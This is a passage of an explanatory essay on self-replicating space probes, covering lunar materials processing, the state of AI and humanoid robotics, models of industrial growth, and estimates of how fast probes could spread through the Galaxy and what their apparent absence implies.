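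This is close to the worked process that Marinko asked for, and it wastes little. The calcium chloride serves as the molten salt, and alumina can also line crucibles, which could help with the refractory problem. But the group worked in a laboratory on Earth, and recycling the reagents would take more equipment. For every kilogram of aluminium in anorthite, the acid leaves about 1.3 kilograms of chlorine in calcium chloride. The salt bath needs only a fixed amount, so a lunar factory would have to recover the rest of the chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon. In the version of the electrolysis in Ellery's 2022 paper, the oxygen also consumes a graphite electrode, and the factory would have to capture the resulting carbon gases to rebuild it.

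Progress on motors has been slower than Ellery expected. In an earlier interview, *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he hoped for a fully working printed motor within a few months. His 2022 paper shows a working direct-current motor made largely by 3D printing, but its coils are wound wire and it had to be assembled by hand. A related motor, with printed gears, moved two hinged panels in a simple demonstration of self-assembly. By then, the group had not printed any vacuum-tube components for its networks. Carleton University's list of the group's publications now includes a 2024 paper on 3D-printing a magnetron, a type of vacuum tube that generates microwaves.

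Other groups are working on single steps. The Danish Technological Institute has a project to turn simulated lunar soil, with its oxygen already removed, into conductive ink and powder. According to 3D Printing Industry's *Researchers turn lunar soil into moon made electronics*, the €155,000 project aims to print a piece of conductive wire, which could lead to antennas made on the Moon. Researchers at Ohio State University used a laser to melt simulated lunar highland soil into strong, heat-resistant parts. Particle News' *Ohio State team laser prints moon soil simulant into durable parts* reports that the material bonded well to a ceramic base but poorly to steel and glass, and that the team has not yet tested it in lunar conditions. *MOONRISE Project Melts Moon Dust in the Einstein Elevator* describes an older German experiment that melted simulated dust into small spheres in a drop tower,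 under lunar gravity and in weightlessness.

Plans for manufacturing in orbit mostly start with supplies from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* predicts that companies such as Besxar will eventually make semiconductors in space. The same website describes Orbital Construction Pioneers' plan to print large structures from plants grown in orbit. In July 2026 the company's chief executive said this was still early research, and that after the material and prototype printer were optimized, the next milestone would be a test on a parabolic aircraft flight. Making chips in orbit could shorten the delivery route, but a factory that depended on machines from Earth would not increase a probe's own closure.

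Machines that make some of their own parts also exist. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print many of its plastic parts, but its motors and electronics come from elsewhere. In a simulation by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, described by Space Settlement Progress, one central machine on the Moon keeps all the advanced equipment and builds simple 15-kilogram robots to dig and haul. The robots have no processor and read their instructions from a physical medium, which the central machine rewrites when they return to charge.

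In the optimistic case, local material makes up 95% of each robot's mass. This figure applies only to the robots, because the central machine, which contains the reactor, processors and precision instruments, never builds a copy of itself. With 40 kilowatts of electricity, the simulated factory built nine robots, but with 20 to 30 kilowatts it built none in the first 30 days. A shortage of potassium for the batteries could also halt production while other metals accumulated.

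### Physics, engineering or cost?

Marinko says that physics does not forbid a self-replicating probe. Several readers went further and pointed to life, which has copied itself from raw materials for billions of years. He replied that cells do this by tolerating errors and losing most of their offspring, which a probe with exact parts and a schedule cannot do. He also said that biological replication takes a long time. That is true of evolution, but a bacterium can copy itself in under an hour. His point about precision is stronger. Although life shows that matter can replicate, it remains an open question whether a machine made of bearings and chips can do so.

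His fourth objection, ageing, comes closest to a physical limit. Radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and repair machines wear out too. Voyager has worked for about 50 years, longer than any other spacecraft, but a slow probe would travel for tens of thousands of years. At a tenth of the speed of light, which Ellery assumes, a probe would reach the nearest star in a little over 40 years. But at that speed, a dust grain weighing a trillionth of a kilogram would hit the probe with about 450 joules, roughly the energy of a pistol bullet.

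The steps for turning rock into a bearing seem to be engineering problems. Each step has at least one plausible method, and some of these methods have worked in a laboratory, but nobody has joined the steps into a chain that runs without outside help. One reader suggested that a probe could start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did. Without calling this impossible, Marinko objected that nobody has counted the stages or worked out how much mass, energy and time each would take, and that people started with concentrated ores, water and air.

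Near Earth, cost is the main obstacle to making chips off-planet, and so to full closure. If 5% of a 15-kilogram robot comes from Earth, one tonne of imports is enough for about 1,300 robots, so there seems to be little reason to build a lunar chip plant. There is no known way for a probe at another star to make its own chips. It could carry a stock of them, but that would limit the number of copies it could make. A reader, Alex Tolley, proposed a version of this in which a factory ship travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot replicate. Marinko liked the idea but noted that adopting it means conceding his point about closure.

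Ellery's results therefore do not support his claim that replication is imminent, although he was still calling it a near-term capability in 2025. The aluminium process ends at wire, the motor still needed winding and manual assembly, and the rover's circuits used transistors from Earth. He makes the claim as part of an argument that alien civilisations would have built such probes long ago. A delay of a century or two would hardly affect that argument, but it matters a good deal on a human timescale. Marinko has meanwhile begun a paper design, Project Hephaistos, which will list every problem he has set aside and the mass of every part that a probe cannot make.

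## How much nearer could AI bring such a machine?

AI could help design a self-replicating probe before launch and operate it after landing. The design work would include choosing materials, planning the chemistry and listing the parts. After landing, the AI would have to run the mine, the factory and the spacecraft with nobody nearby to make repairs. During design, its owners can use as many computers on Earth as they will pay for and discard bad answers, but on a distant asteroid the AI would have only the computer that came with it, and one bad decision could wreck the factory.

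Earlier researchers worried mostly about the second job. Borgue and Hein kept their probe small partly because they judged the AI of 2020 unable to run a large factory. In 2018, Hein and Baxter expected replicating probes to need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. They put the median forecast for AGI around the middle of this century.

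### Designing the machine on Earth

AI has advanced quickly since then, most clearly in software and mathematics. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have begun to prove long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. One of those companies, Anthropic, said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, by its own count, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. But Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks current systems are not close to AGI, and his attempts to have them do his job failed.

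Much of the missing design work is calculation, such as working out the flowsheets and stage counts that Marinko could not find, or searching for a substitute for Freitas's molybdenum. AI that writes engineering software well could plausibly speed up this work. It might also show that no small set of machines can copy itself, which would be useful to know before anyone tried to build one.

Code and proofs are unusually easy to check, however: a computer can often test a program or verify a formal proof in seconds, so an AI can make thousands of attempts in a day. To learn whether a furnace lining survives 1,000 hours of use, someone has to run a furnace for about six weeks or trust a simulation validated by earlier furnace tests. AI could therefore bring a complete paper design much nearer, but shorten the testing far less.

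### Running a factory without help

Hein and Baxter gave a formal reason to doubt that AI trained in our solar system could run a probe at another star. They used a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which is, in simplified form,

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g).

Here V is the expected reward, between 0 and 1, for a system pursuing goal g in environment μ. The sum runs over all environments and goals, weighted by their probabilities, ν and γ. Hein and Baxter claimed that a pre-trained system earns almost no reward in an environment unlike its training data. If so, Π falls towards zero as the new star system becomes less like our own. An onboard 3D printer would give the probe more possible actions, but Hein and Baxter argued that the probe's training data would still limit what it could do with them.

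The formula doesn't prove the claim, because Hein and Baxter assumed the near-zero reward. Robotics companies have since measured how far performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, trained several versions of its π0.5 model, leaving out a different kind of training data each time. It then measured how often the robot followed instructions in tests that did and did not resemble its training.

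| Training data | Familiar tests | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 86% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 86% | 80% |
| Without the earlier data from other types of robot | 74% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 33% |

Without the data from other homes, the robot followed only a third of the unfamiliar instructions. With all the data, it did at least as well on unfamiliar tests as on familiar ones. Varied training evidently helps a robot cope with new conditions, so Hein and Baxter's assumption looks too pessimistic for places that partly resemble the training data. However, these are the company's own figures, and following an instruction is easier than finishing the task.

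Robots still do not finish tasks reliably. The robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system on chores such as making beds, folding towels and putting away toys in 30 homes that its robots had never visited. Figure counted 237 successes in 420 attempts, or about 56%, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*. In November 2026 the company also posted a video of a robot picking up an apple again after someone had moved the table. Playtech.ro's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* cautions that one company video is not independent verification.

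Copying a factory would also take far longer sequences of work than a household chore. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, describes a Figure robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions and no human help. If any failure ends the job, a robot needs a 98.9% success rate per action to complete 61 in a row half the time. For 10,000 actions, it needs a 99.993% success rate. Robots can avoid this requirement by noticing mistakes and trying again, but only if the mistake hasn't ruined the part or the machine. Figure's robots have also sorted parcels for eight hours in a live broadcast, which shows more endurance, but the task was repetitive.

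Factories on Earth mostly avoid these problems by keeping the work predictable. Epoch AI, a research institute, excluded the large majority of today's industrial robots from its 2026 assessment of autonomous robots because they follow scripts or have human operators. A replicating factory could also use scripted robots once its parts and materials were uniform. It would need adaptable robots mainly for digging, repairs and the first setup, because rocks and breakdowns vary.

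Homes have items such as beds and towels in common, and a company can always collect robot data in more of them. Nobody has comparable data from robots refining metal on an asteroid. Operators on Earth could gradually collect it by steering the first robots on the Moon and recording the results. A probe at another star would depend on what earlier machines had learned in our solar system. The same minerals should behave the same way there, so the gap may be smaller than Hein and Baxter assumed, but the first factory would have to deal with any surprises alone.

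AI is already used in space for narrower tasks than self-replication. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) describes how Stanford researchers used machine learning to help robots on the International Space Station plan their movements 50–60% faster. It also mentions the computer vision that guided NASA's 2020 Mars mission to its landing site, and the Ingenuity helicopter's 72 autonomous flights there. These systems plan movement or interpret images, while a replicator would have to do both and also control furnaces, chemical plants and machine tools for years.

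The computer needed to run the AI could make a probe heavier and harder to copy. Hein and Baxter estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in 2050–2060. Even the low end would be hundreds of times the mass of Borgue and Hein's probe. Near Earth, one computer could control many simple robots, but every interstellar copy would have to carry its own. Chips are also the parts a probe is least able to make, so more capable AI could lower a probe's closure if it needed more chips.

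### Are language models the wrong kind of AI?

Ellery agrees that a probe needs capable AI but doubts that large language models, today's leading approach, can provide it. He thinks they suit the human social world but not the wider physical one, because they do not learn by sensing and moving. For starships he prefers "symbolic-neural" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and ties each symbol to something the machine can sense.

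His criticism is strongest against models that learn only from text. But Binder notes that robot developers now use the same general training methods on recordings of people operating robots remotely, and that the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Physical Intelligence's tests show that web images and text can also help with physical work. Removing them from the training data made no difference to the familiar tests but cut success at following unfamiliar instructions from 94% to 80%.

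Removing the data from other homes reduced performance much more, which partly supports Ellery. Physical experience seems to matter more than knowledge from the web, at least in these tests. But the results suggest that developers can add that experience to current methods, and they give no reason to think that a probe would need a different kind of AI. Ellery may still be right about rules, because a furnace controller with explicit temperature limits would be easier to check than one that had only learned from examples. A probe could use both explicit rules and learning.

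### Musk's "legion of Optimi"

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has proposed a much simpler approach. On 3 February 2026, in a post quoted by Finviz, he wrote that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus "will be the first Von Neumann machine", able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet. In June, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, asked him whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. According to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026), Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one.

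Robots and solar panels would supply labour and electricity, but they would still need a mine, a refinery, a chip plant and a spacecraft, or the tools to build them. Tesla's Optimus robot contains many of the parts that are hardest to make away from Earth, including computer chips, batteries and custom gears. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* names three outside companies that will supply components for mass production.

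Tesla's robots have done much less than Musk's statements imply. In January 2026, a few days before the first statement, he told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. A Bulgarian news report, *Роботът на Tesla Optimus ще може да мие чинии до 18 месеца*, says the robot's chores in earlier demonstrations included stirring food, vacuuming and putting bags in a bin. It also quotes Musk as saying that no humanoid robot can yet wash, dry and put away a plate by itself, and that Optimus may do so in 12 to 18 months. Dir.bg reports that remote operators controlled some of the robots' actions at an event in October 2024, which Tesla did not explain at the time.

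Tesla began making its first production-quality Optimus robots in October 2026. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that these will collect training data before they do any productive work in Tesla's factories. People and conventional machinery therefore still build the robots. Optimus has not reached phase A of the NASA team's programme, in which a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. Even if Tesla reaches its target of a million robots a year, its production line will add a fixed number each year, just as deliveries from Earth would add a fixed number to a partly closed fleet.

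Musk expects Tesla to deliver Optimus robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the AI, the hands and the robot's durability all need more work first. Musk wants to make sure a robot does not wear out after a month of use. The NASA team's lunar factory would take a working year to copy itself, so if its robots lasted only a month, the factory would have to replace each one about twelve times to make one copy.

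Binder thinks hardware is not what holds robots back. He points out that amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. These are good reasons not to insist on human-like hands, and a space factory could use grippers designed for its own machines. But they don't address wear, which matters more when the same factory has to make the replacements.

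In November 2026 Musk named mining and ore processing as possible jobs for Optimus, according to the Russian news report *Роботов Tesla Optimus отправят добывать полезные ископаемые и перерабатывать руду* (2026). Those jobs would be a more relevant test for a probe than washing plates. But his forecasts have been unreliable. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that in January 2025 he projected 50,000 to 100,000 robots for 2026.

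### Could industry on Earth copy itself first?

AI might also bring probes nearer by transforming industry on Earth. If robots can do every job in the factories that make robots, industry can grow by copying itself. Researchers at Forethought call this an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. They discuss an argument that industry could double every week, and the limits natural resources would impose.

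Growth could speed up, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. The essay *the industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If each doubling took a year at first, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. If this continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to slow the growth before then.

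Energy is one such limit. A reader of the essay objected that it may badly underestimate the shortest possible doubling time for a solar-powered factory, because building the next factory takes a certain amount of energy. The NASA team's lunar factory would use 1.7 megawatts for a working year to make 100 tonnes of new factory. Doing the same work in a week would take about 88 megawatts, and each copy would need a solar canopy about 52 times as large, which would take still more energy to build. Weekly doubling therefore requires far more efficient processes as well as faster robots.

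Binder's estimate is slower and easier to check. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one held. He adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, then uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. In its standard form, the method looks for the largest growth factor α for which some mix of industries x satisfies

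Bx ≥ αAx.

A lists what each industry uses up or ties up in a period, and B lists what that industry has at the end of the period, including its remaining machinery. The inequality must hold for every product, so a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of electricity. If α is 2 over a year, the economy can double in that time.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Other minerals are a weaker constraint, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output.

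Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow about twentyfold before workers ran short. All of this assumes AGI, and Binder says nobody knows whether that will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

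Binder's yearly doubling happens to match the NASA team's "strawman" replication time but does not support that choice. The economy he models already has closure, since its 402 industries supply one another and have Earth's air, water and ores. His result shows how fast such an economy could grow if machines replaced the workers, but not whether it could fit into a seed.

An industrial explosion would still make that question easier to study. Researchers would have far more factories and robots for testing furnace linings, bearings and simpler ways of making chips, and launches would probably become cheaper. But cheaper launches would weaken the already weak economic case for full closure near Earth. People might then work on shrinking a whole industry into a seed only if they wanted to send probes to other stars.

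## How fast could probes spread, and what does their apparent absence show?

Suppose someone sends a small probe to another star, where it can build all the industry it needs to copy itself. The time its descendants take to reach the rest of the Galaxy depends mainly on how far apart they stop, how fast they cruise, and how long each one takes to build a copy.

### The speed of the front

The front is the edge of the region that probes have reached. Let the stops be d light-years apart, the cruising speed v (as a fraction of the speed of light, c) and the build time b years. A probe takes d/v years to reach its next stop, and its first copy leaves b years later. The front therefore advances d light-years every d/v + b years, and its speed is

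d / (d/v + b).

A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to cover 10 light-years. If it then takes 400 years to build copies of itself, the front of the expansion moves 10 light-years every 500 years, or 0.02c. At that speed, it would take 5 million years to cross 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy's disc.

| Hop (light-years) | Cruising speed | Build time (years) | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
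|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1c | 400 | 0.02c | 5 million years |
| 10 | 0.1c | 10 | 0.091c | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 0.1c | 1,000 | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 100 | 0.1c | 400 | 0.071c | 1.4 million years |
| 10 | 0.01c | 400 | 0.007c | 14 million years |
| 10 | 0.01c | 10 | 0.0099c | 10.1 million years |

Cutting the build time from 400 years to 10 makes the front advance 4.5 times as fast for probes travelling at 0.1c, but only 1.4 times as fast for probes at 0.01c, because slow probes spend most of their time in flight. Freitas expected a build time of about 1,000 years for his starprobe. Even a build time of 10,000 years would give a crossing time of about 100 million years, or 1% of the Galaxy's age. As long as the factory works, arguments about the Galaxy's history therefore don't depend much on its speed.

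The number of copies each probe makes does not appear in the formula. If each probe makes ten copies instead of two, probes reach the remaining stars behind the front sooner, but the front moves no faster.

The formula assumes that some copies always head outwards. A single craft that chose every direction at random would typically need 100 million hops of 10 light-years to get 100,000 light-years from home, which would take 50 billion years at 500 years per hop. Drake (1985) describes a model by William Newman and Carl Sagan in which colonisation spreads like a diffusing gas. That model seems to fit settlers who move on when they run out of room better than machines built to move on.

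### Published estimates for the Galaxy

In 1975, the astrophysicist Michael Hart made an early estimate of how fast human-like colonists could spread. According to Gizmodo, he calculated that a wave of ships travelling at 0.1c would cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years without stops, or in 2 million years if each colony paused before building more ships. With 10-light-year hops, the 2-million-year figure allows a pause of about 200 years at each stop.

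In 1980, Tipler considered self-replicating probes instead of colonists. He assumed a universal constructor with roughly human intelligence and rockets like those of his day, and concluded that the probes could explore the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. Crossing 100,000 light-years in that time requires an average speed of about 100 kilometres per second. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, so the probes would need considerably better rockets than the one that launched it.

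In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated the spread star by star. Their probes explored a box of up to 200,000 stars, about 190 light-years across, starting at 0.00003c, which the researchers took as roughly Voyager's speed. In powered flight, the probes slowed down at every star and then accelerated again. With slingshots, they swung past each star to pick up some of its motion around the Galaxy, eventually reaching about 0.01c. Replication cut the time to explore the box from about 10 billion years to 5–10 million with powered flight, and from 100 million years to about one million with slingshots. Extrapolating to the whole Galaxy, Nicholson and Forgan estimated 100 million years with powered flight and 10 million with slingshots.

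Nicholson and Forgan's estimate for powered probes cannot be right at the speed they chose. At 0.00003c, a probe covers only 3,000 light-years in 100 million years and would take more than 3 billion years to cross the disc. They extrapolated from the number of stars instead of the distance, which probably explains the error. Their slingshot estimate is possible only if the probes average 0.01c, about their top speed. Slingshots would still allow a crossing in a small fraction of the Earth's age, while powered flight at Voyager's speed would take most of it. The simulation left out the stars' drift past one another, which might carry slow probes across somewhat faster.

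The simulation also sets the build time to zero, because it assumes each probe builds its copy in flight from gas it sweeps up. But at one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a one-square-metre collector would gather only about 0.16 grams over 10 light-years, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. A metal probe would therefore have to stop and mine material for its copy.

Another estimate relies on doubling alone. In a calculation by the physicist Gregory Matloff, described on Centauri Dreams, the number of occupied systems doubles every 500,000 years and reaches 68.7 billion (2^36) after 18 million years. But the slowest method of travel he considers is an unpowered swing past giant planets, and at Voyager 1's speed a probe would cover only about 1,000 light-years in that time. A sphere of that radius around the Sun contains roughly 17 million stars. To reach tens of billions of systems on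 Matloff's schedule, the probes would have to spread outward at least fifty times as fast.

### Other galaxies and the problem of stopping

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach instead of spreading by short hops. Machines would first take apart the planet Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. If they started with one square kilometre of panels and took five years to turn rock into working collectors, they would finish in about 31 years, because each new collector would power more mining.

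The swarm would then power fixed launchers that fire probes at 50–99% of the speed of light. About 116 million galaxies are within reach at 50%, and about 4 billion at 99%. Each arriving probe would build its own collectors and launchers and send probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations would be enough to reach every accessible star. Build time would hardly matter, because each line of probes would stop to build only two or three times instead of thousands.

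The six hours in the title are the time the swarm would need to collect the launch energy in Armstrong and Sandberg's most demanding case. That figure depends on a replicator weighing only 30 grams, a mass they chose partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, air and water, and doesn't have to make a computer. With a replicator of 500 tonnes, their rounded figure for Freitas's design, the swarm would need 11,400 years at full output to power the same launches, which is still brief by cosmic standards.

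A launcher at home can't slow a probe down at the other end. If the probe brakes with a rocket, the mass it needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose. At speeds well below that of light,

m0 / m1 = e^(Δv/w),

where m0 is the mass before braking, m1 the mass that comes to rest, Δv the speed lost and w the speed of the exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg used the relativistic version. They assumed a fission rocket with an exhaust speed of about 0.04c, and found that stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light would take a probe of 31 tonnes. If the exhaust were half as fast, the mass ratio would be squared and the probe would weigh about 30 million tonnes. They admitted that the efficiency of the fission rocket was perhaps their least conservative assumption.

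Stopping from 0.1c is easier. With the same fission rocket, the probe would need to weigh about 12 times as much as the equipment it delivers. But a copy that leaves without a launcher must also carry fuel to speed up, which raises the ratio to more than 150. An ideal fusion rocket would reduce that ratio to about 11. Nobody has built either engine. From 0.01c, braking with the fission rocket would add only about 30% to the mass, but the equipment would have to survive 1,000 years on each 10-light-year flight.

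Other ways of braking are less certain. A magnetic sail would slow a probe by pushing against the magnetic field and thin gas between the stars, but no one has tested one in flight. A star's gravity is too weak to stop a fast probe. By the formula that Nicholson and Forgan used, a probe passing just above the surface of a Sun-like star at 0.1c could change its velocity by at most 13 kilometres per second out of 30,000. Their slingshot probes never stopped, so they didn't need to brake.

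Even at 0.01c, probes would have had plenty of time to cross the Galaxy by now, so the difficulty of braking from higher speeds is a weak objection to the idea that they could have done so. It is a much stronger reason to doubt that people will soon send a factory to another star at 0.1c. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites Breakthrough Starshot as a sign that people might reach that speed within decades, but Starshot's gram-scale craft would fly past their target without slowing down.

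### The Hart–Tipler argument

If probes can cross the Galaxy in a small part of its history, their apparent absence needs explaining. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Hart was apparently the first to publish the inference "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". Tipler strengthened the argument by invoking self-replicating probes and later extended its conclusion from our galaxy to the whole universe.

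The argument starts from four claims that cannot all be true:

- Many technological civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy, some of them long before ours.
- At least one of them could build self-replicating probes and chose to release them.
- The probes would have spread to every star by now.
- No probe is in the solar system.

Hart and Tipler rejected the first. The spreading times support the third if the machines last and keep copying themselves, but the argument gives no independent reason to accept the second or the fourth.

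Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimated how many probes should be in the solar system today. He multiplied the number of societies that had ever lived around a star, counting colonies separately, by the fraction that launch probes, the number of missions per society and the fraction of the Galaxy that each mission reaches. His lowest inputs were 100,000 societies, of which a tenth launch one mission each and reach 1% of the Galaxy. These give 100 probes, and his highest inputs give 100 billion. But he assumed that at least one society in ten launches probes. If self-replicating probes are impossible, that fraction is zero and the formula gives zero probes.

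Freitas disputed the fourth claim in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), calling the whole argument a sophism. According to Nicholson and Forgan's summary, he argued that nobody has shown that alien machines are absent from the solar system, and that a probe designed to hide would go undetected.

### Would unchecked copies consume the Galaxy?

Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 by disputing the second claim. They argued that unchecked copies would keep multiplying until they had turned the Galaxy's matter into more copies, so a prudent civilisation would see the danger to itself and others and never build the first one.

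The arithmetic behind this fear can be reproduced with Freitas's figures. The Galaxy's stars have a combined mass of roughly 10^41 kilograms. Starting from one 443-tonne seed and doubling every 53.7 years, the probes' total mass would exceed that after 118 doublings, or about 6,300 years.

No fleet could do this, because a probe travelling at 0.1c covers at most 630 light-years in 6,300 years. A sphere of that radius holds a few million of the Galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars. Once the machines near home have used up their material, only those near the front can keep multiplying. The spread therefore takes at least as long as crossing the Galaxy, which is millions of years at the front speeds calculated above.

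Nearly all of the mass is also inside stars, where machines designed to mine asteroids couldn't use it. The asteroid belt has about a billionth of the Sun's mass. Within one planetary system, however, distance offers little protection. If supplies of material and energy kept pace, Freitas's seed would need only 53 doublings, or about 2,800 years, to exceed the mass of the belt. Sagan and Newman's warning applies better to a single planetary system than to the Galaxy, and it still applies on the slower timetable.

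Their explanation of the absence is weaker than their warning. It works only if every civilisation that could build such a probe held back. The worse the danger, the fewer exceptions there can have been, because one reckless launch would eventually have reached us. Kipping notes that other astronomers call such reasoning the "monocultural fallacy", because it assumes all civilisations make the same choice.

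Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the probes down. Wiley considered a similar proposal, in which probes that changed during copying prey on the others, and doubts that hunters could keep up. If hunters have to stop and replicate as often as their prey, they advance no faster. A hunter that stops less often could overtake the leading probes, but only in the direction it is travelling. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Forgan, which found that predators would generally not reduce the number of probes by much.

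Wiley also thought the fear of runaway copies was exaggerated, because a civilisation at least a thousand years ahead of ours could build strong safeguards and highly intelligent probes. He believed Sagan and Newman feared a different case, in which a civilisation "slightly more advanced than us" recklessly adds replication to an otherwise ordinary spacecraft. If people built a self-replicating probe this century, they would be much closer to that case.

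### Kipping's model of the whole universe

David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended the argument to the whole universe in a preprint of June 2026. Earlier models had done this with more elaborate assumptions. Kipping wanted a model simple enough to interpret, so he used only three inputs: how often a galaxy produces an expanding front, how fast the front moves, and how early the first one could start. The front could be anything that spreads and leaves no new observers behind it, not only self-replicating probes.

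A galaxy remains empty if it has not launched a front itself and no front from elsewhere has reached it. If X is the expected number of launches that would have filled the galaxy by now, and launches occur independently, the filled fraction of the universe is

f = 1 − e^(−X).

In a universe that did not expand, X would be

X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴,

where λ is the launch rate per galaxy, n the number of galaxies per unit of volume, u the front speed and T the time since launches became possible. The term λT covers the galaxy's own launches, and the rest covers launches elsewhere. Three of the four powers of T come from the growing volume of each front, and the fourth from the growing number of launches. Kipping's full calculation allows for the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread. He counts only the original launches because copies can't overtake the front that their ancestors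 started.

If fronts move at 0.1c and the first could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one galaxy in a million would need to have launched one for half the universe to be full today. With a more cautious start at 7.3 billion years, the figure is one in 240,000. For fronts moving close to the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. The change from partly to almost completely full is sudden, since ten times as many launches would raise the filled share from half (X = 0.69) to 99.9% (X = 6.9).

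These numbers limit the rate of successful launches, but a low rate could have many causes. Civilisations may be rare, or common but unable or unwilling to build such a machine. The model also leaves out some of the hardest engineering. With Kipping's density of galaxies, neighbours are typically about 15 million light-years apart, and a probe travelling at 0.1c would take 150 million years to cross that distance. A build time of 400 years is negligible by comparison, but the probe would have to work after a flight three million times as long as Voyager's so far.

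If fronts remove potential observers, our existence alone is also weak evidence about how full the universe is, as Kipping accepts. Nobody would be left in the filled regions to ask the question, so in a large enough universe, even one that is 99.9% full, anyone who asks will be in one of the remaining gaps.

Kipping then considers another rule, the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. If civilisations and launches become more common together, there are few observers at low launch rates, because life is rare, and at high rates, because the fronts have removed them. The number of observers is greatest at X = 1, when 63% of the universe is full. Under this rule, such fronts probably exist. But philosophers disagree about the rule, and he says no definitive theory settles the matter, so it would be unwise to base a forecast about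 real machines on it.

### Quiet probes and where to look for them

Kipping's fronts would leave no observers. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, proposes a quieter form of expansion in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also a preprint of June 2026. He argues that a civilisation with AI-run industry in space would want backups of its knowledge and biology around other stars, and that small, inconspicuous probes would be the sensible way to make them.

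Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each then produced two or three more from local material, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. The probes would be fast enough to spread this widely, since at 0.01c they cover 30,000 light-years in 3 million years. Ivliev allows for partial replication and spare parts, but he does not show how a 10-kilogram machine could carry the necessary equipment. Borgue and Hein's far less capable probe has 45 kilograms of mining and printing equipment alone.

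Ivliev argues for expansion on the grounds that backups of a civilisation are worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster at home, V is the value of what the backups would save, and c is the resources the programme would use. He measures c in energy, which makes it tiny. The formula leaves out the damage the probes might do, which was Sagan and Newman's objection. Ivliev answers that a careful civilisation would limit replication and keep the ability to shut each probe down, but he doesn't explain how it would do so across thousands of light-years.

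Ivliev concludes from the lack of any known probe that old civilisations of this kind probably never arose near enough to reach us. The alternatives he lists are that they expand very sparsely, that they are here but undetected, or that they all refrain from expanding. He prefers his own explanation because it does not require many independent civilisations to behave alike. But the probes he describes are quiet, which makes non-detection a much better explanation than it would be for large probes. He acknowledges that quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion.

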